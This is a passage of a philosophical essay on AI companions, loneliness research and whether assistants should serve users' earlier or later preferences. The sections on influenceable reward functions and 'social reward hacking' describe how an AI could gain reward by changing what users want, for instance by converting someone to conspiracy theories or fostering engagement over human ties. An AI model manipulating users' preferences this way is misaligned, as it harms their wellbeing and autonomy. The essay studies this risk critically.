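Learning has direct experimental support. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, which is too short to form much of a habit. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had asked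 for a human but got an AI rated its support as highly after the chat as people who had asked for an AI had expected to beforehand.

The same experiments also suggest that people learn about whichever partner they get. A short chat with a kind stranger changed preferences much more than a short chat with an AI did. Among people who talked to a human, about 62% had originally asked for an AI, but only 46% wanted one next time. Among people who talked to an AI, the share barely changed, from about 68% to 70%. People also found the stranger far less judgemental than they had feared, so some of the initial preference for AI seems to have come from underestimating other people.

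Learning about AI doesn't so easily explain why fewer people in the 28-day trial chose a human. They could pick both, so being pleasantly surprised by ChatGPT gave them no reason to leave out their friends, unless they took the question to be about their favourite. Kirk and colleagues' results also fit this explanation poorly. If people were learning how good warm AI is, we would expect their opinion of it to rise along with their demand for more. Instead, they found it less engaging and felt less understood as the weeks went by.

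Adaptation alone could not have produced the difference between the topic groups, because the researchers assigned topics at random and people with few friends should have been about equally common in each group. A lack of company could still have made some people more responsive to personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found a hint of this among people who already socialised little. Those assigned personal topics ended up socialising slightly less than comparable people in the open-ended group. But participants were only moderately lonely on average, and more than a third were married, so isolation probably wasn't the main cause of a shift of this size.

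Habit would explain why repeated exposure to a warm model raised demand for AI companionship while a single session had no lasting effect, and why some people wanted the AI more while liking it less. But Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own. If a growing compulsion had caused the shift in preferences, the people assigned personal topics should not have been less dependent, because their preferences shifted the most. Any habit that formed was also a habit of confiding, since daily use for impersonal topics had no such effect.

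Overall, learning probably explains a good part of the move towards AI, and habit is a plausible contributor. The move away from humans is harder to account for. Shi and colleagues describe both as path dependence, in which one choice makes the next choice of the same kind more likely, but any of the three processes would produce that. They differ in what else one should expect to see:

| Process | Who should change most | When | After a month without the assistant |
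|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | People who had underrated AI support | Early, and then little more | The change mostly lasts |
| Adaptation | People with little company | As they lose hope of finding any | It lasts until good company is on offer |
| Habit | Frequent users, whatever they think of the support | Steadily, with repeated use | It fades |

A trial could test these predictions by counting each person's confidants at the start, then asking every week whom they would turn to and how good they expect each kind of support to be. Some participants could only read other people's conversations with the assistant, so they would learn about it with little chance of forming a habit. After the month, everyone could go without the assistant for another month, while a random half received regular visits. A preference for AI that faded in both halves would look like habit, and one that faded only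 among people with visitors would look like adaptation.

### Rewards that training can influence

If an assistant can change what its users approve of, training it to win their approval could reward it either for serving the wishes they already have or for giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function, a rule that scores whatever happens. They replaced it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and allowed the AI's actions to move the person from one state to another. Write θ₀ for the person's state of mind at the start, θₜ for her state at step t, and θ_H for her state at the end. R_θ(t) is the score that someone in state θ would give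 to what happens at step t. An AI could then maximise any of these totals:

- the initial reward, Σₜ R_θ₀(t), which scores everything by what she wanted at the start;
- the final reward, Σₜ R_θ_H(t), which scores everything by what she wants at the end;
- the real-time reward, Σₜ R_θₜ(t), which scores each step by what she wants at the time.

The three totals are the same when preferences are fixed, but they differ in one of the paper's examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first showing scores −100 points by his current preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. Over three or more steps, the real-time reward is highest if the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind, where the change can't be reversed. If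 the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final reward, since people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Within one exchange, this mostly rewards flattery and persuasion. It gives the assistant no reason to cultivate Mara's tastes over six months, because the score for each reply doesn't depend on what she will think months later.

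Slower influence can still enter training in at least two ways. A company might optimise directly for long-run satisfaction or return visits, or it might retrain its assistant every few months on fresh ratings from people whose preferences the last version has already changed. In the earlier example with isolated users and everyone else, A won 53% of comparisons, and the trained assistant gave it 77% of the time. Suppose that living with this assistant changes the raters' preferences slightly, so that A wins 56%. If the company retrained from the same starting point with the same penalty, the new assistant would give A about 92% of the time. This would happen without anyone at the company deciding that people should want more of A, and without the assistant planning it.

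Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call one version of this problem "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants and perceives in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, but harm her long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then nobody is watching for it.

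### Mara in January and in June

Suppose Mara will use one of two assistants for six months. One always gives replies like A, which invite her back, and the other always gives replies like B, which help her keep up with her sister. In January she can imagine both futures and rate each out of 10, but by June she will have lived through only one.

| | Future with A | Future with B |
|---|---|---|
| Mara in January | 3 | 6 |
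| Mara in June, after living it | 8 | 7 |

She may still rate reply A higher on a January evening, even though she would rather not spend six months that way.

A scores higher by Mara's later preferences, 8 to 7, but B scores higher by her earlier ones, 6 to 3. Learning more about what she wanted in January or June won't resolve this disagreement, so a developer who wants to satisfy her preferences still has to decide whether to go by the earlier or the later ones.

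The later self's judgement deserves some weight, because she has experience that Mara lacked in January, and people often fear a change that they later welcome. But this rule compares an 8 and a 7 given by two different versions of Mara in June, and the one who lived with A may just be easier to please. As with the desire machine, the rule would also favour any assistant that persuaded her to rate whatever happened a 10. And although the Mara who lived with A has learned a lot about the assistant, she has learned nothing new about her sister or the neighbours, who might also have pleasantly surprised her, as the experiments with strangers suggest.

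The advantage of using the earlier self's standards is that the assistant has not yet influenced them. An assistant that answers to her can't gain by changing her standards, but it can still hold her to wishes she would have outgrown. Suppose we swap the columns for the Mara who gave up on people after years of rebuffs. In January she values a future with A at 6 and one with B at 3, because B keeps pointing her towards people. In June she would value A at 7 if she had used A, or B at 8 if she had used B and found that her sister was glad to hear from her. The earlier-self rule now picks A and leaves her as withdrawn as the rebuffs made her. Many people who sided with the earlier self in the original case will want to side with the later one here, although the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, which seems sinister or benign depending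 on the story told about the influence.

An AI that serves a person's earlier preferences can also influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

One compromise is to score each month by what Mara wants at the time, but whether A or B then scores higher depends on how many months are counted. Suppose her monthly score rises in equal steps from January to June, from 3 to 8 with A and from 6 to 7 with B. Over those six months, A totals 33 and B totals 39. If the June scores then continue, A gains a point on B every month, draws level at the end of December and leads after that. A developer planning for six months would therefore choose B, while one planning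 for two years would choose A.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that people might well object to or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful rule allows an assistant only if every self the user might have, with any assistant or none, would consider it at least as good as no assistant. Suppose that in January Mara values a future without an assistant at 5, which rules out A. The June Mara whom A would have produced still has a veto, even if the developer never builds A. If she would rather have no assistant than one that keeps mentioning her sister, B is ruled out too, and Mara gets neither.

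Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to avoid this deadlock. They agree that the careful rule would often recommend inaction, but argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose that an AI should improve people's estimated wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit is on conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. Another is on how much the person, once changed, would regret the outcome.

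The limit on regret gives Mara little protection. After six months with A she values that life at 8, and if she has also come to think little of B, she regrets nothing. The limit on inner conflict protects her better, as long as she still thinks of herself as a good sister but her evenings leave no time to be one. If A also led her to stop seeing herself that way, the conflict would disappear and so would the objection. Kanwal and Tran present their scheme as a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how to measure each layer and how much conflict to allow.

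*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, developers need to understand the mechanism behind the change before deciding whether to follow it. That seems right for Mara. Her 8 in June deserves more weight if it comes from having learned what the assistant is really like than if it comes from habit or from her sister having stopped writing. But the developer has to choose in January, and the data that would distinguish these explanations arrive later, if at all.

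When nobody can tell, one modest option is to pick the future whose lowest score is highest. In the original case that is B, which never falls below 6, while A starts at 3. Choosing B leaves Mara 1 point worse off by June's figures and 3 points better off by January's, if we can compare the figures at all. In the swapped case the same rule picks A and leaves the disappointed Mara alone with the assistant, which may be respectful or may waste her remaining years.

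A better reason for B is still that it keeps Mara's sister within reach, since Mara could switch from B to A in an evening but might not manage to switch from A to B.

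## Whether an assistant's company is good for someone with little other company

Reply B is useful to Mara because she has a sister who writes to her. The man whose illness keeps him at home has had no visitors for two years and may have no messages to answer. If he asks an assistant to keep him company in the evenings, refusing seems unkind, but agreeing would not be kind if he ended up lonelier by spring. The results of studies on AI use and loneliness, which covered periods from fifteen minutes to a year, appear at first to conflict.

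### Fifteen minutes of company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI company relieves loneliness. In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Before and after, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who talked to the AI and by 7.1 points among the 46 who talked to a person, about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case. It rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference.

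The researchers conclude that the AI did as well as a human. But the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be as much as 7 points in either direction, which is as large as the benefit itself. The human partner was also just another paid stranger, which made the comparison an easy one for the AI. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, and a current assistant might do better.

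In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a newer chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions. The conversations lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, and were still lowering it on the seventh day. But the relief showed little sign of lasting until the next day. Over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before each conversation. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The researchers suggest that people may have found it comforting just to be asked every day how they felt.

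A third experiment tested what made the difference. The researchers gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions and had 1,381 people talk to one version each. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not fall with a bot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The companion's advantage went mainly with how far people felt heard, meaning that it seemed to listen with attention, empathy and respect. So a developer can make the same model much more comforting by changing its manner, at least for one conversation. (In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra lift in mood from a warm manner shrank over time.)

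De Freitas and colleagues also looked at reviews of six apps, including Replika and ChatGPT. On every app, reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave higher ratings than those who didn't, for example 4.73 against 3.96 on Replika. The apps may have helped these people, lonely people may be more generous reviewers, or people whom an app didn't help may have been less likely to mention their loneliness. Whatever the reason, a company that trained on these reviews would learn disproportionately from lonely people's approval.

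### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief builds up over time. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes their trial, in which 296 first-semester students did one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. The students filled in a loneliness questionnaire before they started and again on day 15.

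According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, students reported less negative feeling after texting a chatbot named Sam than after writing in a journal. But over two weeks, loneliness fell by around 2% in both groups, compared with around 9% among students who texted another student.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Li thinks Sam may have helped less because students had less chance to give something back, since they offered much less empathy to Sam than to each other. That is plausible, but the human pairs had other advantages. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they had met briefly in person before texting, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged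 contact details at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as a friend would.

The trial is therefore good evidence that introducing new students to each other helps them more than introducing them to a chatbot, but weaker evidence about why. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

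### What surveys of users can show

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI about their wellbeing, their chatbot use, and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. These people reported lower wellbeing than people who used chatbots as intensively for other purposes (standardised coefficient −0.48). People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason.

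This is only a correlation, and each person answered only once. Using a chatbot for companionship may make people unhappy, or unhappy people may seek companionship from one. A lack of friends could also cause both. When the researchers included the number of confidants in their model, the coefficient was only −0.22, but that model also left out how intensively people used chatbots.

For the man at home, the important comparison is between users with few confidants and users with many. If companionship from a chatbot made up for a lack of friends, it should be associated with better wellbeing among people who have few friends. Zhang and colleagues instead found that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same extent however many confidants people had.

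The results for overall intensity of use are more encouraging for isolated people. Heavier use went with higher wellbeing in general, and the coefficients imply that this link was strongest among people with few confidants. It was about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average number of confidants and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but the same figures would appear if chatbots helped people without friends the most. The link disappeared among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

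Stanford's summary, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, reports that users with limited social networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. This finding comes from a single survey, which can't show that anyone's loneliness changed. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism and social network size did, among other factors.

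Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about equal.

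The order of events makes it less likely that loneliness alone explains the link, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, someone whose health is slowly failing might first talk to a chatbot more and then feel more cut off, even if the chatbot had no effect. The result also relied on a single question about emotional isolation. Greater chatbot use didn't predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

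### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also reported more social support and more in-person contact. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

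These effects are small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who agreed to give up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. About 86% of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group, though the results were similar after adjusting for this. The trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

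Hardly any of these people had been using ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. The researchers think an assistant can replace the small requests that bring people into contact. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the AI. Only about 8% of written answers explicitly mentioned this kind of switch, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, so the switch may explain only part of the effect.

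If this explanation is right, the benefit of giving up an assistant depends on who else is around. Without one, Mara might ask her neighbour how to bleed a radiator and stay for tea, while the man at home would have to look it up.

### Why the results differ

Differences in when the researchers measured loneliness explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a conversation and found that people felt better. Li and colleagues measured it at the end of two weeks and found no lasting benefit, although students' moods had improved after their chats with Sam. The control group's results in the week-long experiment also fit this explanation. An assistant could relieve someone's loneliness every evening without making them less lonely the following week.

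The studies also compared AI with different things. Talking to an AI did better than sitting alone for fifteen minutes, no better than writing a one-sentence journal over two weeks, and worse than texting a fellow student who might become a friend. All three results could be true of the same product. Zhao and colleagues compared people's normal lives with AI to two weeks without it, and a person's normal life may include friends whom the AI has partly displaced. Fang and colleagues couldn't compare life with and without AI because their month-long trial required everyone to use ChatGPT.

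None of these studies recruited people for having little company. The participants were online workers, new students, Character.AI users, general samples of adults, and people who used ChatGPT for work. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. For the man at home, the best guess is that an assistant would make many evenings easier but leave him about as lonely overall. It might help him more than that because he has so little other company, or it might make him lonelier in ways a two-week study wouldn't detect.

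### Whether an assistant can be a friend

Even if the man's evenings improve, some critics would say that he still has no company. In one traditional view, friends want things to go well for each other. Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it would be absurd to wish a bottle of wine well, except by hoping it keeps so that one can drink it. A friend must be someone for whom things can go well or badly. If that isn't true of an assistant, the man can't want anything for its sake, and if the assistant cares about nothing, it can't want anything for his. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots don't create a meaningful sense of connection because "in the end, there's nothing there".

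A defender could question whether AI systems will always lack interests of their own, but the man's case doesn't depend on that. He can say that he never claimed to have a friend. People who live alone often keep the radio on for company, and nobody objects that the radio doesn't care about them. If the conversations comfort him, a hedonist has no reason to discount that comfort just because it comes from an AI.

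People who know they are talking to an AI still seem to get comfort from it, at least at first. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, some people talked to a chatbot that pretended to be human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points (0.30 standard deviations) among the 32 who believed it, and by 6.8 points (0.25) among people who knew they were talking to an AI. Because the group who believed it was small, and people who were easily fooled may have differed from the rest, the experiment can't show that knowing makes no difference.

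On the preference satisfaction theory, it matters what the man wants from the conversations. If he wants somebody to understand what the last two years have been like, and no one is there to understand, his wish remains unfulfilled however well the assistant responds. He may still feel heard, which is what De Freitas and colleagues measured. If he wants to go over the day aloud and get a sensible answer, the assistant can give him that.

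Li's suggestion about giving something back makes the objection more concrete. The man may miss being useful to people as much as he misses their sympathy. A company could try to supply that too, by making its assistant seem to need him. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which Replika users came to see their chatbot as having emotional needs and felt obliged to it. An assistant that asked the man to cheer it up might well lower his score on a loneliness questionnaire. Many critics would still think he was worse off, because he would be giving his care to something that didn't need it when a neighbour might have been glad of it.

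### Losing practice

Another objection is that if the man only ever talks to something patient and agreeable, he may get worse at talking to people, who interrupt and need things explained. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan call this "social deskilling" in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises their argument, people with strong social ties tend to use AI to supplement them, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation with a partner, while isolated people are more likely to use it in place of human company. If so, AI could help well-connected people prepare for social situations and leave isolated people with even less practice.

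The paper offers a framework for existing evidence rather than new data, and its idea has a precedent. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues found that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers returned to the same households a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. But in a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. The internet of the 1990s at least put isolated people in touch with other people, which an assistant doesn't do unless someone designs it to.

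The evidence for a similar divide with AI is still thin. In the Character.AI survey, companionship use looked about equally bad for people with many confidants and people with few. If the divide were widening, it should look worse for people with few. Some isolated people also report large benefits. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty of them said, unprompted, that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, but these benefits are serious, and nobody has yet measured the loss of practice to weigh against them.

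An assistant can also help people practice for difficult conversations. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (described by the Association for Psychological Science), people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Reply B offers Mara much the same help. But she needs someone to have the conversation with, so this benefit may go mostly to people who already have friends and family.

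### When loneliness is useful

The pain of loneliness gives people a reason to find company. De Freitas and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI companions, also describe loneliness as a state that urges people to seek social connections. Critics worry that an assistant will relieve the pain without removing its cause, like a painkiller that lets someone keep walking on a broken ankle.

None of the outcome studies tested this directly. Zhao and colleagues found that people socialised more without AI, but those people had mainly used it for work, so they had probably not given up a source of comfort. Folk and Dunn's results are consistent with the worry, but also with several other explanations.

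The argument also assumes that lonely people can do something about their loneliness. Mara, six weeks after her move, could knock on her neighbour's door, and she might do so after an unpleasant evening. The man at home has been lonely for two years, and nobody has visited him as a result. Making his evenings worse would be cruel and probably wouldn't bring him any company.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the chance of finding company matters. Suppose that a month alone is worth 0 to Mara, a month with only an assistant is worth 2, and a month with a friend is worth 6. While she has no friend, she has a 10% chance each month of making one, and the friendship would begin the following month. An assistant that always replies like A makes her evenings comfortable enough that she goes out less, and her chance drops to 5%. One that always replies like B comforts her just as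 much but raises her chance to 15%.

| | Total over one year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 29 | 89 |
| Assistant that replies like A | 35 | 87 |
| Assistant that replies like B | 49 | 118 |

Over one year, A is better for her than no assistant, because the comfort outweighs the delay in making a friend. At about 22 months she is equally well off with or without it, and after that she would have been better off without it. A two-week or even one-year trial would have shown A to be good for her.

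If Mara had no chance of making a friend, either assistant would be worth 24 over one year and 48 over two, compared with 0 for no assistant, and the critics' argument would give her no reason to refuse the comfort. So it matters a lot whether a person really has no prospect of company, and who decides that.

### The best available option

The psychologist Paul Bloom and his co-authors, and the philosopher Nancy Jecker, defend AI companionship for people who have no realistic alternative. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mostly about risks, allows that AI companions might particularly help people who face barriers to ordinary social life, such as disability. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips: "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them." She adds that people shouldn't let chips replace better food.

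Defenders argue that the man is better off with an assistant's company than with none, even if a friend would be better still, and he has no human company and can't get any. Objecting that the assistant isn't a real friend doesn't answer this argument, because he isn't choosing between the assistant and a friend.

The case for an assistant's company is fairly strong when his alternative this evening is to sit alone. The short experiments suggest that talking to an assistant would make him feel less lonely for a while. The relief may be gone by morning, but a tablet that eases back pain for six hours is worth taking even if it never heals the back. The student trial is a reason to compare the assistant with other things he could do alone, since keeping a journal reduced loneliness just as much over two weeks. But he could do both, and Sam improved students' moods more than the journal did.

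The answer may change if we compare the assistant with the company the man could have with help. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by phoning them two to five times a week for about ten minutes. The pairs of students in Li's trial needed only a brief first meeting and a messaging app. The man could do either from home, as long as his texting partner came to him for the first meeting. If somebody is willing to arrange this, he has an alternative, and the argument's first premise is false.

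Other people are also partly responsible for the man's lack of company. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* quotes a ChatGPT user who had lived outside the United States and blamed American life for the need to turn to ChatGPT, because "there's no real human interaction". The man's former colleagues could visit him, and his council could pay for a befriending scheme. If they assume the assistant is his best option, they may feel less need to do either, and their assumption would then be part of the reason he has no alternative.

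It would be unfair to compare the assistant with help that will never come, though. A befriending scheme with a two-year waiting list is no use to him this winter. He may also dislike the volunteer, or be too tired for calls on most days. The comparison should be with help that someone could provide without unreasonable burden and that he would be free to refuse.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. The man can't set up a befriending scheme, so when he decides how to spend tonight, he should compare the assistant with sitting alone. His council can, so it should compare the assistant with phone calls and visits when it decides how to spend its money. The council would be wrong to use his comparison and conclude that he is already looked after, and anyone who told him to switch off the assistant because the council ought to have sent somebody would be just as wrong.

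The company that trains the assistant can't send him visitors, but it can decide whether the assistant helps him find some. Several critics object mainly to how companies make these decisions, and *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises two such critiques. Jacobs (2024) argues that AI companions reproduce loneliness in a new medium without lastingly reducing it. Muldoon and Parke (2025) write of "cruel companionship", in which products exploit loneliness through designs that maximise engagement. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* replies that longer use can also make an assistant better at practical tasks such as scheduling, provided its designers keep working to prevent dependence.

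The defenders' argument doesn't justify training an assistant to reply like A. It shows that company from an assistant can be better than none, but Mara gets company from both A and B. If the man at home says he has nobody and wants to talk, an assistant trained to reply like B could talk to him for as long as he likes, and at some point offer to help him write to an old colleague or find a telephone befriending service. If he says no, it could go on keeping him company. To justify leaving out the offer, the developer would need another argument, for instance that he has heard such offers before and finds them humiliating.

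## Who may judge that a wish comes from deprivation

Suppose Mara writes to an AI assistant that she doesn't want friends. Someone at the company that trains it, who has never met her, decides she only thinks so because people have been unkind to her. If she insists that she is happy, they can say that a person who had adapted would say the same, and if she gets annoyed, they can say the subject may be painful, so nothing she types can count against their diagnosis.

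The paternalism objection is that calling a preference adaptive gives other people a reason to discount what someone says about her own life, and that they will mostly do this to people who already struggle to be heard. An isolated woman who says she is content has to explain herself, while a popular man is rarely asked whether he really wants his dinner parties. She loses the authority to say how she is doing, in addition to having gone without company.

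The objection holds even if people are sometimes wrong about their own lives, as long as outsiders are wrong more often and someone else usually bears the consequences of their mistakes.

### Disabled people who say they are doing well

Many disabled people say that they value being disabled, and others have long tended to put this down to adaptation. Campbell and Stramondo's review of *The Minority Body* sets out three of Barnes's replies. One is that this explanation assumes what is in dispute. Another is that it would apply far too widely. Men can't become pregnant or breastfeed, so if a limited range of options made contentment suspect, we should also distrust men who say they like being men.

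Barnes's remaining reply uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which happens when a hearer believes a speaker less because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes says that we have no good grounds for diagnosing adaptive preferences in most disabled people who speak well of their lives, and that habitually doing so is testimonial injustice. She also argues that common sense has a bad track record, since most people in the 1950s thought it obvious that being gay was less good than being straight.

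Campbell and Stramondo agree with much of this, but they worry that the rule against assuming what is in dispute applies to both sides. If nobody may dismiss what disabled people say by assuming they are badly off, perhaps nobody may rely on it by assuming they are well off. Mara's word would then not be evidence either way. This seems too strict. People normally believe one another about such things without first checking that their circumstances are good, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever doubts her.

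How much to believe Mara also depends on what she is claiming. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, argues that a woman deaf from birth is a very good judge of whether she is happy and values being deaf, but a weaker judge of whether she would have been happier hearing. He applies the same limit to himself. He feels sure he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but he has never tried the alternative. So Mara knows best whether she enjoys her evenings. If she says she would be no happier with friends, her claim deserves more weight than the same claim from someone who has never had friends, but she is still guessing about people she hasn't met.

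Marsh also describes a case similar to the Mara who has always liked solitude, in which hermits have neither the wish nor the capacity to enjoy relationships and say that this is just a way of being different. Marsh finds it hard to argue convincingly that the hermits are missing something, though many people would say they are. The hermits could use Barnes's reasoning and point out that majorities have often been wrong about how minorities are doing. Marsh concludes that Barnes's argument, like the one she criticises, may apply more widely than its defenders want.

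Marsh still favours trust, partly for consistency. If ordinary psychological processes hide from disabled people how badly their lives are going, the same processes are at work in everyone else. A developer who doubts Mara's contentment on these grounds should also doubt the popular man's. Marsh's other reason is the moral risk of disbelieving people who are right about their lives, which can be painful and disrespectful. He thinks this risk matters less with hermits because there are so few of them, but a great many people talk to assistants for company. Trusting lonely users also carries a serious risk, because a company that believes someone who has only given up hope may never offer her help.

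### Dupes and bargainers

Feminist philosophers have had a similar argument about women who accept unequal treatment. According to Natalie Stoljar, a woman does not act autonomously when she acts on oppressive norms she has absorbed, such as the idea that her worth lies in her looks. Anita Superson says that women in such conditions act on "deformed desires", which can't really be their own. Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, objects that both judge women by general rules instead of looking at how each woman decided. Sperry describes six ways a choice can be related to a deformed desire. The woman is autonomous in some of these cases but not in others, and Sperry argues that neither Stoljar nor Superson can tell them apart.

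The phrase in Sperry's title comes from Uma Narayan, who warned against treating women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts her example of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say openly that seclusion limits their education and leaves them dependent on men, but also that it brings benefits, including a higher standing than other Muslim women. They understand this trade-off and have views about whether it is worth it.

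The man whose illness keeps him at home might talk about his assistant in the same way, saying that it isn't a friend and he wouldn't choose it over one, but that, unlike his brother, it never tires of him. If someone told him that his wish came from deprivation, he would already have taken that into account.

Other people have taken much less into account, and questioning may not reveal it. The encyclopedia also describes a successful student who spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she feels she doesn't have the right look. If asked to reflect, she might endorse this, because the ideal is so ingrained that she would judge it by its own standards. A widow who has absorbed the idea that nobody wants to hear from widows might endorse her evenings alone just as firmly. Sperry is right to demand attention to the individual, but that attention won't always show whether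 a wish comes from deprivation.

Ordinary people seem able to think that someone has adapted to her situation without taking her less seriously. Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues, in *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives*, surveyed lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often said that she had adapted, but also tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. Their judgments varied with their own gender and politics, but not with the culture in which the story was set.

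These results suggest that people can judge a preference to be adaptive without disrespecting the person who holds it, at least when they talk about one story. But some respondents tended to blame the woman. If people think a choice was free, they may hold the person who made it responsible for what follows. A company could likewise reason that Mara chose her evenings and so has only herself to blame if her sister stops writing. And if the answer depends on the politics of the person judging, a company could get different answers depending on whom it asks.

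### Khader's conversation

Khader wants to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without most of its condescension. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she says that the main role of autonomy in political thought is to limit paternalism, because we defer to people about their own lives when we regard their judgements as their own. If a theory makes good social conditions part of autonomy, deprived people lack autonomy by definition, and their judgements lose that protection. This is why she defines adaptive preferences in terms of flourishing, not autonomy.

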